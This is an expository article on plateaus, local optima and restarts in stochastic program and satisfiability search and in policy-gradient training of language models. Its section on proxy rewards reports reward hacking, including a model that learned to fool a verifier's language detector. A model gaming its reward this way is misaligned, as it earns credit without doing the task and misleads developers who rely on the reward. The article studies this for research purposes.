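# Local optima and plateaus when training policies against imperfect rewards

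## Searching for a solution and training a policy

Stochastic search and reinforcement learning both solve problems by trial and error, which is useful when scoring an answer is easy but working out the best one directly is hard. A stochastic search holds one candidate solution, makes a random change to it, and uses the score to decide whether to keep the change. Reinforcement learning adjusts a *policy*, a model that assigns a probability to each possible output, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it on language models that have already learned to predict text. Both methods often stop improving well short of the best answer. A further problem with reinforcement learning is that the score used in training usually only approximates what the developers want.

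Searching for a small computer program is an example of the simpler of the two methods. In *Adaptive Restarts for Stochastic Synthesis*, Koenig, Padon and Aiken (2021) start from a program that always outputs zero and look for one that gives the right output on a set of test cases. Each step makes one small random edit, such as replacing a bitwise AND with an OR, and recomputes a cost, for instance the number of wrong bits across all the tests. The algorithm keeps any edit that doesn't raise the cost, and occasionally one that raises it a little. It holds only one program at a time, and that program is the search's current position.

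A policy's position is its set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Together they determine the probability of every possible response to every prompt, including bad responses. When a search moves from program A to program B, B replaces A as the current solution, but a policy that has moved towards B may still produce A 40% of the time, and one more training step may change that to 39% or 41%.

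### Landscapes, plateaus and local optima

People who study search picture the score as a *landscape*, in which each position's height is its score. A landscape also has to define which positions are next to each other. A position's *neighbourhood* is every position one step away, so it depends on which steps the search method allows.

In *When Gravity Fails*, Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz define plateaus and local minima exactly for a standard logic problem, in which a program must set true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions. Two settings are neighbours if they differ in one variable. The height of a setting is the number of conditions it violates, so lower is better. A plateau is a connected region of settings with equal height, extended as far as possible. If every setting just outside the region is worse, the plateau is a minimum, and it is a local minimum if a lower one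 exists elsewhere. If at least one setting just outside is better, the plateau is a bench, and the settings on it that have a better neighbour are its exits. They compare greedy search to a marble rolling downhill. On a plateau, no gravity acts on the marble, and it wanders at random until it finds an exit or runs out of momentum.

A *plateau* is a region where the score is nearly constant, so it gives almost no guidance on where to go next. A *local optimum* is a position that scores higher than everything within one small step of it, though a better position exists farther away. These definitions are slightly loose so that they fit training as well as search. A search can get off a plateau that has exits by wandering long enough. To leave a local optimum, it has to accept a lower score for a while or take a bigger step.

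Each training step slightly changes all of a policy's parameters, which are real numbers. Frank and colleagues thought it unlikely that problems with real-valued scores have plateaus in their strict sense, and for a policy the word has to mean a slope so slight that progress is negligible. Such a plateau is easy to confuse with *slow convergence*, where the method always moves toward the best point but takes very long to reach it. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that a simple kind of policy, trained with exact gradients, always reaches the best average reward eventually. Its shortfall after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. The constant can be enormous if the best output ever becomes improbable during training, so a run that is certain to succeed can appear stuck for longer than anyone would keep running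 it.

### How training moves a policy

The simple policy in that proof gives each output y its own adjustable number, called a logit and written θ(y). A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / (the sum of exp(θ(z)) over all outputs z)

A higher logit means a higher probability, and the probabilities always add up to 1. If r(y) is the reward for output y, the policy's expected reward is the average over everything it might produce, with each output weighted by its probability:

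V = the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all outputs y

A *policy gradient* method changes the parameters in the direction that raises V. To find that direction, consider what happens when one logit θ(y) goes up slightly. The probability of y rises at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)), and the probability of every other output z falls at the rate π(y)π(z). Multiplying each change by the matching reward and adding everything up leaves a short rule:

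rate of growth of θ(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − V)

The bracket on the right is the output's *advantage*. Training compares an output's reward with the policy's current average, so a reward of 0.6 pushes an output up while the average is 0.3 and pushes it down once the average has passed 0.6. The factor π(y) scales the push by how often the policy produces the output, so an excellent output that the policy almost never produces gets almost no push. Training also rarely samples such an output, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the push stays small even with exact gradients, which include every output whether or not it has been sampled.

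Suppose there are only two outputs, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the policy produces A with probability p. Then V equals p, A's logit grows at the rate p(1 − p), and B's logit falls at the same rate. That rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, about 25 times slower. The softmax slows learning further, because near p = 0 a given change in the logits barely changes the probability. With both effects, A's probability climbs roughly 640 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%.

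If the policy follows the rule in continuous time, A's probability takes about 54 units of time to rise from 1% to 50%, and about 506 units if it starts at 0.1%. Halfway through the longer run, A's probability is still only about 0.2%. A plot of the expected reward would look flat at that point, although this landscape has no local optimum and the policy has been improving the whole time.

If the rewards of A and B are closer together, the rate becomes p(1 − p) times the difference between them. The rate is therefore small when the policy almost never produces the better output, when it almost always does, or when the two rewards are nearly equal. With a third output, training can also stall in a less obvious way, because the probability of a common output that is only fairly good can grow at the expense of a rare one that is better.

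The rule is exact when each output has its own logit, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a tabular policy. A real language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so pushing one response up also pushes up similar ones. Shang and colleagues give the general version, in which each output's logit also receives a share of the push on every other output, in proportion to how similar the model's internal features for the two outputs are. The simple rule is still a good guide to where the probability goes, though similarity between outputs can weaken a stall or make it worse.

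Nobody can compute V exactly for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. The usual algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimisation), RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). All three sample responses, score them, estimate each one's advantage and shift the policy towards responses with a positive advantage. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that they differ mainly in how they estimate V. PPO trains a second network to predict it, RLOO averages the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt, and GRPO averages the rewards of the whole group, then divides the advantage by the spread of those rewards. PPO and GRPO also clip their updates to avoid moving the policy too far from the one that produced the samples (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

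Policy updates can still fade despite these differences. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that RLOO's update on a prompt scales with p(1 − p), where p here is the share of sampled responses that are correct, and GRPO's scales with the square root of p(1 − p). GRPO's factor shrinks more slowly as successes become rare, but both factors are zero when every response fails or every response succeeds.

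### The reward in use and the reward in mind

So far r has meant "the reward", but Shang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The *ground truth reward* would express exactly what the designers want, and it is rarely available. The *proxy reward* is the one used in training.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. For code, the proxy is often a set of unit tests, which are automatic checks that run the program on chosen inputs. A program can pass all of them and still fail on an untested input. For mathematics, the proxy is often an answer checker, which compares the final answer with a stored solution. It typically doesn't check the intermediate steps, so it accepts a right answer that came from bad reasoning. It can also reject a right answer because it can't parse the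 formatting.

The logit rule uses the proxy reward, not the ground truth reward. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the expected proxy reward never goes down during training. The expected ground truth reward has no such guarantee, and rises only to the extent that the outputs gaining probability are good. A run can therefore end in four ways.

| | Ground truth reward rises | Ground truth reward does not rise |
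|---|---|---|
| **Proxy reward rises** | Training does what its designers hoped. | The policy earns more reward without doing the task better. This is where reward hacking belongs. |
| **Proxy reward stalls** | The policy improves in a way the proxy does not register, mostly by luck. | The policy is stalled, whatever the cause. |

*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that scores poorly on the ground truth reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) constructs an example in which the verifier, the program that marks each response right or wrong, checks only part of the response, so correct responses and hacks earn the same reward. A group containing only correct responses and hacks produces no update because all its rewards are equal. When the group also contains failures, training makes both correct responses and hacks more likely. The experiment also has true correctness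 labels, so it can measure gains in verifier reward separately from gains in correctness.

Most training runs lack such labels, and the nearest substitute is a stricter test on problems the policy has not trained on. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) plots the training reward, which includes partial credit, next to the share of held-out problems on which the policy's output passes full formal verification. If the reward had risen while the verified share stayed flat, the policy would have been gaining only partial credit, but the two rose together. On one task, repairing the annotations that a proof of correctness needs, the reward started near zero and the verified share rose from 3.1% to 68.8%, so failing at nearly everything at the start is not enough reason to give up on a policy.

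The ground truth reward can rise while the proxy reward is stalled, though this would be odd. If two outputs get the same proxy reward but one is better, random variation in the samples can shift probability towards the better one without changing the proxy reward, but nothing in training favors that direction. Razin and colleagues prove that when the proxy is flat because it barely separates the likely outputs, any reward, including the ground truth, rises very slowly.

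### What a flat curve can mean

The proxy reward can stop rising during training for several reasons, which need different treatment. The policy may never produce a correct answer, in which case the gradient is zero and learning stalls, as Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) observe in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* Or it may already solve nearly all the training problems and have little left to gain from them, the case that *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's developers could usually trace a plateau to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible, or faults in the verifier or the data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. This is one team's experience with one model, but it suggests that errors in the reward, and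 not only the difficulty of the task, can cause a plateau. Petrenko and colleagues add that the policy can narrow onto a few familiar answers early in training and stop trying others.

The average reward alone is often not enough to distinguish these. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published field guide to small training runs, recommends a different first check for each signal. If the reward stays at exactly zero, it recommends checking whether rewards vary within a group and whether the program that extracts the answer works. If the reward is above zero but the share of solved problems stays flat, it recommends first checking whether the model can reach a solution at all.

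Errors in the reward don't always lead to hacking or stop training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly every correct answer. The models Qwen and OLMo both improved at the task after a delay, Qwen by learning to answer in Chinese and OLMo by learning to fool the language detector. A verifier that rejects every answer in one subject area is worse, because changing the style of an answer doesn't increase the reward, so training on that area can at best plateau. Shang and colleagues prove that some errors even make the ground truth reward rise faster than training on the ground truth itself would.

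A policy in training holds a probability for every output, while a stochastic search holds a single candidate, so we need to find out which of the stalls familiar from search can also happen to a policy. We also need to find out whether a given error in the reward creates a stall, removes one, or lets the proxy reward keep rising while the policy gets no better at the task.

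## How stochastic search gets stuck

A search over computer programs is useful for studying stalls because a person can read the program at each position. Koenig and colleagues ran their search many times on the same problem and plotted the cost over each run. The cost drops, hovers around one value for thousands or even millions of steps, and then drops again. Runs spend most of their time on these plateaus, so a run's length depends mainly on how hard its plateaus are to leave.

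### The loop, the cost and the acceptance rule

The random edit at each step may insert an instruction, replace one operation with another, or make an instruction read a different input. The algorithm rejects any edit that would give the program more than 16 parts, and it stops when the cost reaches zero or the steps run out. One processor core runs about 339,000 steps a second, so 100 million steps, the usual limit in these experiments, take about five minutes.

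Koenig and colleagues tried three cost functions. Each is zero only for a program that passes every test.

- *Hamming cost* is the number of wrong bits across all the tests.
- *Incorrect test cases* is the number of tests with at least one wrong bit.
- *Log-difference* treats outputs as whole numbers. Each wrong answer adds 1 + log₂(the gap between the output and the right answer).

Suppose the right output for a test is 8, which is 1000 in binary. A program that outputs 7, or 0111, has all four bits wrong, while a program that outputs 0 has only one wrong, so the program that outputs 0 has the lower Hamming cost. Under log-difference the order is reversed, with a cost of 1 for the 7 and 4 for the 0. Under a count of incorrect tests, the two are tied. These three measures produce different landscapes over the same programs and possible edits, so a search that makes steady progress on one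 may stall on another.

The acceptance rule compares the new cost with the old one plus a random margin:

accept if new cost ≤ old cost − β · ln(u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1

The logarithm of u is negative, so the margin is always positive, and the search accepts every edit that doesn't raise the cost. It accepts an edit that raises the cost by d with probability exp(−d/β). With β = 1 and Hamming cost, this probability is about 5% for an edit that adds 3 wrong bits and about 0.25% for one that adds 6.

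The parameter β controls how readily the search accepts edits that raise the cost. If β is very large, the cost hardly matters and the search becomes a random walk through all programs. If β is close to zero, the search accepts only edits that keep or lower the cost, so it can't escape a local optimum. Changing β changes which programs the search can practically reach from its current one, even though the cost of every program stays the same.

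### A plateau made of equivalent programs

To see what a plateau consists of, Koenig and colleagues cut the language down to eight simple operations and searched for the program or(shl(x), x), where shl shifts the bits of x left by one place and or combines the result with x. They tracked the 35 programs that the search visited most often and measured how often it moved from each one to each of the others. A simulation using only these 35 programs closely reproduced the run times of the real search.

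On random 64-bit inputs, the all-zero starting program gets about 48 bits wrong per test, while a program that returns x gets only about 16 wrong. The search soon finds a program that returns x, and then it stalls. Many programs return x, such as or(x, x), and(x, x) and or(x, 0), and they all have the same score. Most edits that the search accepts from one of them lead to another, so it keeps moving between programs that do the same thing.

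A few edits lead off the plateau. From or(x, x), replacing either argument with shl(x) gives the solution. From plain x, the search needs two edits, one to introduce the or and one to introduce the shift. The extra edit adds little to the total time, because the search moves around the plateau much faster than it finds a way off.

Koenig and colleagues treat the whole plateau as one state with a fixed chance p of leaving at each step. The chance of still being there after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the wait follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the average wait is 10,000 steps, half of all runs leave within about 6,900, and fewer than 1% are still there after 50,000. Time already spent on the plateau doesn't shorten the remaining wait, so a run that has been there for 30,000 steps still has an average of 10,000 to go.

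In the same small search space, one group of programs produces almost the right output but includes an unnecessary right shift followed by a left shift, which loses the lowest bit. Such a program gets at most about one bit wrong per test, so its cost is far lower than that of x. Even so, in measurements, the search took longer to reach the solution from this group than from x or from the initial zero program. Koenig and colleagues explain that these programs need substantial changes to become correct, even though their output is nearly right.

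The low value of the cost function also makes it hard to go back. With 100 random tests, returning directly to x would add about 1,500 wrong bits, and no useful value of β allows that. The search has to find another way out, and there are few. In this example it rarely enters the misleading region, so the region has little effect on the average run time. Such regions can matter much more on other problems, and a policy in training can likewise settle on mediocre outputs.

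### Plateaus in satisfiability search

The true-or-false logic problem from the previous section is simple enough for researchers to map its plateaus completely. Its conditions are called clauses. GSAT, the classic search method for this problem, starts from random settings and repeatedly flips whichever variable leaves the fewest clauses violated, breaking ties at random. After a fixed number of flips without a solution, it restarts from new random settings.

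Selman and Kautz (1993), in *An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing*, tracked GSAT on a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses. Only about the first 5% of the run was steady descent, and the search spent nearly all the rest on plateaus. On a formula with 500 variables, the plateaus were longer still. They also found that starting from better settings than random ones saved hardly any time, because it shortened only the descent, which was already short.

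Frank and colleagues concluded that the number of violated clauses is a crude measure of how many flips away a solution is. They constructed a formula with four variables and 14 clauses that illustrates this. Its only solution sets all four variables to true. Setting all four to false violates just one clause, yet this position is as far from the solution as possible, and it is a local minimum because each of its neighbours violates at least two clauses. Setting only the first and last variables to true also violates one clause, but this position is on a bench, and a search can reach the solution from there in two flips without ever increasing the number of violated clauses.

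Frank and colleagues then measured how common each kind of plateau is in larger random formulas. They ran GSAT until it reached a chosen number of violated clauses, then listed every position on that plateau. In formulas with 100 variables, about 85% of the plateaus with one violated clause were local minima. So a search that is one clause short of a solution usually can't leave its plateau by any sequence of level or downhill moves.

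Most of these minima were small. In formulas with 430 clauses, the median size was 48 positions, although 35 of the 900 minima had more than 1,000. Benches were typically 10 to 30 times larger than minima. Most had many exits, but a handful had so few that a search could wander on them for a very long time. These figures describe the plateaus that GSAT tends to find, and a different search method might find different ones.

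The minima were also shallow. In a separate test on formulas with 50 variables, the search could usually escape by temporarily violating one more clause. It was hard to find which clause to violate, since an exhaustive search for an exit sometimes had to examine tens of thousands of positions. Frank and colleagues think this explains why GSAT improves when it sometimes flips a random variable. An occasional bad move is enough to leave a shallow minimum, whereas plain GSAT returns to the minimum immediately after any step up.

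When the number of violated clauses stops changing, the search could be on a bench, which it can leave given more time, or in a minimum, which plain GSAT can leave only by restarting. Frank and colleagues could tell the two apart only by listing every position on the plateau, which isn't practical when the plateau is very large.

### How plateaus add up to run times

Real program searches usually cross more than one plateau. If the plateaus come one after another, the total time is the sum of the time spent on each. One of the problems Koenig and colleagues studied has three plateaus, but a single geometric distribution fits its run times best because the last plateau takes much longer than the other two.

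If the plateaus take about equally long, the sum of their times follows a *gamma distribution*, which is more tightly bunched than the distribution for a single plateau. The mean run time is about 1.2 times the median with two equal plateaus, and about 1.4 times with one. Koenig and colleagues call run times *heavy-tailed* when the mean is much larger than the median, and they include gamma distributions in that group, but very long runs are relatively less common with several equal plateaus than with one.

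Very long runs become common when there are several routes to the solution and some are far slower than others. The average wait on a plateau is 1/p, so small differences in p have large effects. A search with a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaving at each step stays for 1,000 steps on average, while one with a 1-in-100,000 chance stays for 100,000. If many routes have average times spread over several orders of magnitude, Koenig and colleagues expect the mixture of run times to approach a *log-normal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the run time follows a bell curve. Their argument is informal, but ten problems picked at random from their benchmark mostly had run times of roughly that shape.

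If run times follow a log-normal distribution, the mean can be far longer than a typical run. When one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, the mean is about 14 times the median. Most runs finish well before the mean, and a minority take so long that they account for most of the total run time.

### When it helps to start again

The obvious remedy for a run that may be on a slow route is to abandon it and start a new one. Suppose 90% of runs take a route that needs 1,000 steps on average, the other 10% take a route that needs 1,000,000, and the waits on both routes are geometric. The overall mean is

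0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,900 steps

Now restart every run that hasn't finished after 3,000 steps. About 95% of the fast runs finish in time and almost none of the slow ones do, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.855. Counting the attempts that fail, an attempt takes about 1,155 steps on average. The expected total is the average length of an attempt divided by its chance of success:

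1,155 / 0.855 ≈ 1,350 steps

Restarting makes the search about 75 times faster but no better at leaving a plateau. The speedup comes from not spending a million steps on a route that the search had a 90% chance of avoiding. A cutoff of 100,000 steps would still help, but much less, with an expected total of about 11,450 steps.

In this simplified example, an even shorter cutoff would be slightly better, because a run on the fast route could finish on its first step. But real searches first have to get down to the plateau. If that takes 500 steps on every attempt, a cutoff of 3,000 gives an expected total of about 1,900 steps, while a cutoff of 600 gives nearly 7,000, because the cutoff ends most attempts soon after they reach the plateau.

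Restarts do harm when every run follows the same route. Suppose the search must cross two plateaus in sequence, with an average wait of 1,000 steps on each. Without restarts, it needs 2,000 steps on average. If it restarts every 1,000 steps, only about 26% of attempts succeed, and the expected total rises to about 3,400 steps, because each restart discards any progress towards the second plateau. On one of Koenig and colleagues' problems, with a high β and the count of incorrect tests as the cost, the search without restarts did better than a standard restart method because the restarts kept sending the search back to an early plateau from which it couldn't reach the solution directly.

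In general, as in these examples, restarting helps if, for some cutoff, the average length of an attempt divided by its chance of success is less than the average run time without restarts. Wörz and Lorenz (2021), in *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms*, prove that such a cutoff exists for every *long-tailed* run-time distribution that meets some mild technical conditions. In a long-tailed distribution, the probability that a run will last any given number of further steps approaches 1 as the run gets longer. An old run then has worse prospects than a new one. On a single plateau, their prospects are equal, except that the new run has to repeat the descent.

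### How common the long runs are

Backtracking search, a different kind of search, provides the most striking evidence for very long runs. It sets one variable at a time and undoes its latest choices when it reaches a contradiction. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) added randomness to such searches and ran them up to 10,000 times on the same problem. One problem was to complete a partly filled square grid so that no symbol appears twice in a row or column. Half the runs solved it with at most one backtrack, but 0.5% hadn't finished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% hadn't finished after a million.

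Gomes and colleagues define heavy-tailed more strictly than Koenig and colleagues do. They require the probability that a run takes longer than x to fall only as a power of x, which rules out a log-normal distribution. The exponents they measured were low enough to be consistent with an infinite mean, in which case the average run time would never settle as more runs were added. The mean is actually finite because a backtracking search eventually runs out of possibilities, but on problems of realistic size it doesn't get that far.

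Restarts worked very well on these problems. For one large grid, about 70% of runs failed to find a solution within 300 total backtracks, and restarting every 4 backtracks reduced this to about 0.01%. Performance depended heavily on the cutoff, the number of backtracks allowed before a restart. On a logistics planning problem, the search needed 1,861 backtracks on average with a cutoff of 16, but 147,816 with a cutoff of 4 and 307,550 with a cutoff of 128,000.

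Gomes and colleagues also ran Walksat, a relative of GSAT, on the logistics problem and found no heavy tail. They explain that backtracking search produces very long runs when it makes a bad early choice and then explores an enormous number of possibilities that all depend on it. A search that changes one complete candidate at a time, as GSAT and Walksat do, can revise any variable at any time, so it avoids this particular trap.

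Restarts therefore help less in this kind of search. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) examines another local search program for satisfiability. Choosing the best restart time for each problem after seeing its run times made the search 1.393 times as fast on average. Calculating restart times in advance from predicted run-time distributions made it only 1.06 times as fast overall.

Wörz and Lorenz found long tails in local search when they compared equivalent versions of the same formula. For each formula, they produced 5,000 versions with the same solutions by adding clauses that follow logically from it. They solved each version 100 times and studied the averages. With one solver, a log-normal distribution fitted these averages for all but 5 of 230 original formulas. The tail therefore comes from differences between equivalent versions, not from luck across runs on the same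 version. This suggests that restarting a stuck solver on a rewritten formula might help. It also shows how much the landscape depends on how a problem is written, even when the solutions are the same.

Plateaus therefore don't automatically produce long runs. The program searches had long runs mostly when β was low and there were both fast and slow routes to the solution. A search stuck on one enormous plateau may take just as long, but restarting won't help because all its runs are slow.

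### Restarting without knowing the cutoff

Choosing the best cutoff requires knowing how run times are distributed, and for a new problem nobody does. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out a solution in 1993, which Koenig and colleagues use as their standard of comparison. It runs a series of independent attempts whose lengths, in multiples of some basic unit, follow the *Luby sequence*:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, ...

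In the Luby sequence, every second attempt of a given length is followed immediately by one twice as long. The first 15 attempts include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. Each length gets 8 units of time in total, so the search spends a fair share of its time on whichever cutoff turns out to be right. If the best fixed cutoff would give an expected time of T, the Luby sequence takes at most on the order of T · ln(T). No method can guarantee better in general without information about the distribution of run times. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) notes that solvers for satisfiability and constraint problems use the sequence.

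The logarithmic factor can still add a lot of time. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) points out that restarting can make a search slower, for example when every run takes the same time. If every run takes exactly 8 units, the Luby sequence uses 24 units on attempts that are too short, then finishes on an 8-unit attempt, for a total of 32. Gomes and colleagues found the sequence too slow in practice on many of their problems.

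The Luby method considers only whether an attempt has finished. Koenig and colleagues' *adaptive algorithm* also uses the cost. It keeps many searches going instead of discarding them, and arranges them in a tree, each with two others below it. On every pass, it runs each existing search for as many steps as its place in the tree has already received, then adds new searches at the bottom. The few places near the top therefore get very long runs and the many at the bottom get short ones, in the same proportions as in the Luby sequence.

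After each search's turn, the algorithm compares that search's cost with the cost of the one directly above it. If the lower search has the smaller cost, the two swap places. Promising searches move up and get more steps, while the others move down but stay in the tree in case the leading search is stuck. The algorithm needs extra memory because it has to store every unfinished search.

The adaptive algorithm assumes that low cost is a sign that a search will finish soon. Koenig and colleagues tested this assumption on two small artificial models. In both, a search starts at cost 100 and moves with equal probability to a plateau at cost 50 or one at cost 20. One plateau gives a 1% chance per step of reaching the solution and the other gives 0.1%. The adaptive algorithm was 31% faster than the Luby method when the lower-cost plateau had the 1% chance, but 46% slower when that plateau had the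 0.1% chance, because it kept giving steps to lower-cost searches that were less likely to reach the solution. The Luby method performed the same on both models because it doesn't use the cost.

The assumption usually held on real problems. Koenig and colleagues compared the methods on 600 bit-manipulation puzzles from the SyGuS competition and 1,000 code fragments from Ubuntu Linux programs. They ran each method 50 times per problem and tuned β separately for each. The table gives the share of problems that each method couldn't solve within an expected 100 million steps.

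| Cost function | Problems | No restarts | Luby | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | SyGuS | 31.3% | 28.2% | 17.3% |
| Hamming | Ubuntu code | 16.3% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| Incorrect test cases | SyGuS | 44.7% | 46.3% | 39.5% |
| Incorrect test cases | Ubuntu code | 15.2% | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Log-difference | SyGuS | 32.8% | 31.8% | 19.7% |
| Log-difference | Ubuntu code | 15.3% | 11.7% | 10.3% |

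At the points compared, the adaptive algorithm was 1.7 to 11 times as fast as the search without restarts and 1.4 to 5.6 times as fast as the Luby method. The worst results all came on the SyGuS problems when the cost function counted incorrect tests. Many of those problems have only a few tests, so the cost function can take only a few values and one plateau often dominates. Luby restarts were slightly worse than no restarts there, and the adaptive algorithm had little information to use.

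The best value of β also depended on whether the search could restart. With Hamming cost on the SyGuS problems, the search without restarts did best at β = 6.05, where it accepts an edit that adds 3 wrong bits about 61% of the time if there are 100 tests. The adaptive algorithm, which can restart, did best at β = 1.82, where it accepts such an edit about 19% of the time. A search that can't restart has to accept many bad edits because that is its only way out of a trap. The adaptive algorithm can accept fewer because if one search gets stuck, another can overtake it.

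### When the score is the problem

The adaptive algorithm failed to solve 28 of the 1,000 Ubuntu fragments in 150 attempts, 50 with each cost function, although the language could express all of them. Sixteen of the 28 needed an unusual constant, which the search has to guess, and even a correct guess may barely lower the cost until most of the surrounding program is right. Seven needed many shifts. A shift moves every bit at once, so a program can be one edit from correct and still have a high cost. Koenig and colleagues argue that other simple cost functions wouldn't remove the difficulty, because each would perform poorly on some programs.

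Selman and Kautz addressed a similar problem in satisfiability search by changing the score during the search. The search algorithm GSAT kept failing on certain graph-colouring problems, and almost every attempt ended with the same few clauses violated. Satisfying those clauses meant violating a larger number of others for a while, so the score, which counted violated clauses, was always better when they were left violated. Selman and Kautz gave each clause a weight, starting at 1, and added 1 to the weight of every clause still violated at the end of an attempt. After enough failures, the weights of those few clauses grew so large that leaving them violated no longer gave the best score.

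On one of these problems, with 200 variables and 2,262 clauses, plain GSAT found no solution in 1,000 attempts, while GSAT with weights found one in 80 of 1,000. Selman and Kautz describe the weights as gradually filling in the local minima. Distorting the score this much did not risk a wrong answer, because the search still stopped early only when its settings satisfied every clause.

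## Whether a trained policy has local optima at all

A stochastic search holds one candidate program at a time, so it may have to accept several worse programs before it reaches a better one. A policy already gives the better program some probability and can raise that probability without first making the worse programs more likely. Whether a policy has local optima therefore depends on how its parameters allow the probabilities to change.

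### Shifting probability to a better output

Suppose first that the probabilities can change in any way as long as they still add up to 1. The expected reward V is an average weighted by these probabilities, so it is linear in them. Now take a fraction e of every output's probability and give it to the best output, whose reward is r*. The new expected reward is

(1 − e) · V + e · r* = V + e · (r* − V)

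If V is 0.4 and the best reward r* is 1, moving 1% of the probability raises V by 0.006. The gain is positive for any e above zero unless V equals r*. Every suboptimal distribution therefore has better distributions arbitrarily close to it, so none is a local optimum.

This holds whatever the rewards are, including rewards that trap a search. In the four-variable formula from the previous section, the all-false setting traps GSAT. A policy that always outputs this setting violates one clause on average. If it outputs the all-true solution 1% of the time instead, the average falls to 0.99. The policy can make this change without outputting any of the bad settings in between.

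If the reward is a proxy, the argument rules out local optima only in the proxy reward.

### One logit for each output

A softmax policy with a free logit for each output can represent any distribution that gives every output some probability. By the logit rule, training changes each logit at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − V). Since π(y) is never zero at finite logits, these rates are all zero only if every reward equals V, and therefore all the rewards are equal. Otherwise, some small change to the logits raises V.

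The landscape can still be almost flat. The gradient is the list of pushes on all the logits, so its length is at least the size of the push on the best output:

length of the gradient ≥ π(best) · (r* − V)

Mei and colleagues use this bound in their convergence proof. It implies that when the expected reward is well below its maximum, it can be nearly flat only if the policy rarely produces the best output. They also show that the factor π(best) is unavoidable, using an example with three outputs whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4. If the policy produces these with probabilities 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5, its expected reward is 0.998 below the maximum, but the gradient has a length of only about 0.0024.

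*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) points out that the gradient also fades when a policy becomes nearly certain of one output, whether or not that output is good. The policy never becomes completely certain, because that would need an infinite gap between logits, but the gradient keeps shrinking as it gets closer. Certainty of a bad output therefore can't be a local optimum for this kind of policy, although a policy that is 99.99% certain of one may behave for a long time as if it were at a local optimum.

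### What a KL penalty changes

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own outputs. Training then maximises

V − τ · KL

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. V is linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so this objective has exactly one peak, at which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). If each output has its own logit, the gradient is zero only there.

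The policy at the peak usually earns less than the highest possible expected reward. Suppose output A has reward 1, output B has reward 0, and the reference policy produces A 1% of the time. With τ = 0.2, the best policy under the penalty produces A 60% of the time, and with τ = 0.5 only about 7%. In the first case, training has found the optimum of its objective when the reward curve levels off at 0.6, even though the run looks stalled. Raising the reward further would take a weaker penalty rather than more training.

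A penalty can also speed up training. Mei and colleagues studied an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. They proved that with exact gradients, a separate adjustable logit for each output and a small enough step size, the gap to the optimum of the penalised objective shrinks exponentially. However, the exponent includes a lower bound on the probability of any output during training, so convergence can still be very slow.

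Agarwal and colleagues use a harsher penalty called a *log barrier*. It is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the uniform distribution instead of the policy's outputs, and it becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. When a single choice has K possible outputs, a barrier of strength λ pushes the logit of a very rare output upwards at a rate of about λ/K, which doesn't fade as the output gets rarer. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of updates then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The barrier is much less useful for a language model, because K would be the number of possible responses and λ/K would be negligible.

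### How shared parameters bring local optima back

Everything so far about logits assumes that training can adjust each one separately. Consider instead a policy with a single parameter θ and three outputs. Each output has a fixed number called a feature, and its logit is θ times its feature. The features are −1, 0 and 1, and the rewards are 0.6, 0 and 1. Writing a for exp(θ), the outputs have weights 1/a, 1 and a, and dividing by the total gives their probabilities. The expected reward is

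V = (0.6/a + a) / (1/a + 1 + a)

| a | Probability of the output with reward 0.6 | Probability of the output with reward 0 | Probability of the output with reward 1 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.594 |
| 0.2 | 80.6% | 16.1% | 3.2% | 0.516 |
| 0.47 | 59.1% | 27.8% | 13.1% | 0.485 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.533 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 16.1% | 80.6% | 0.826 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.990 |

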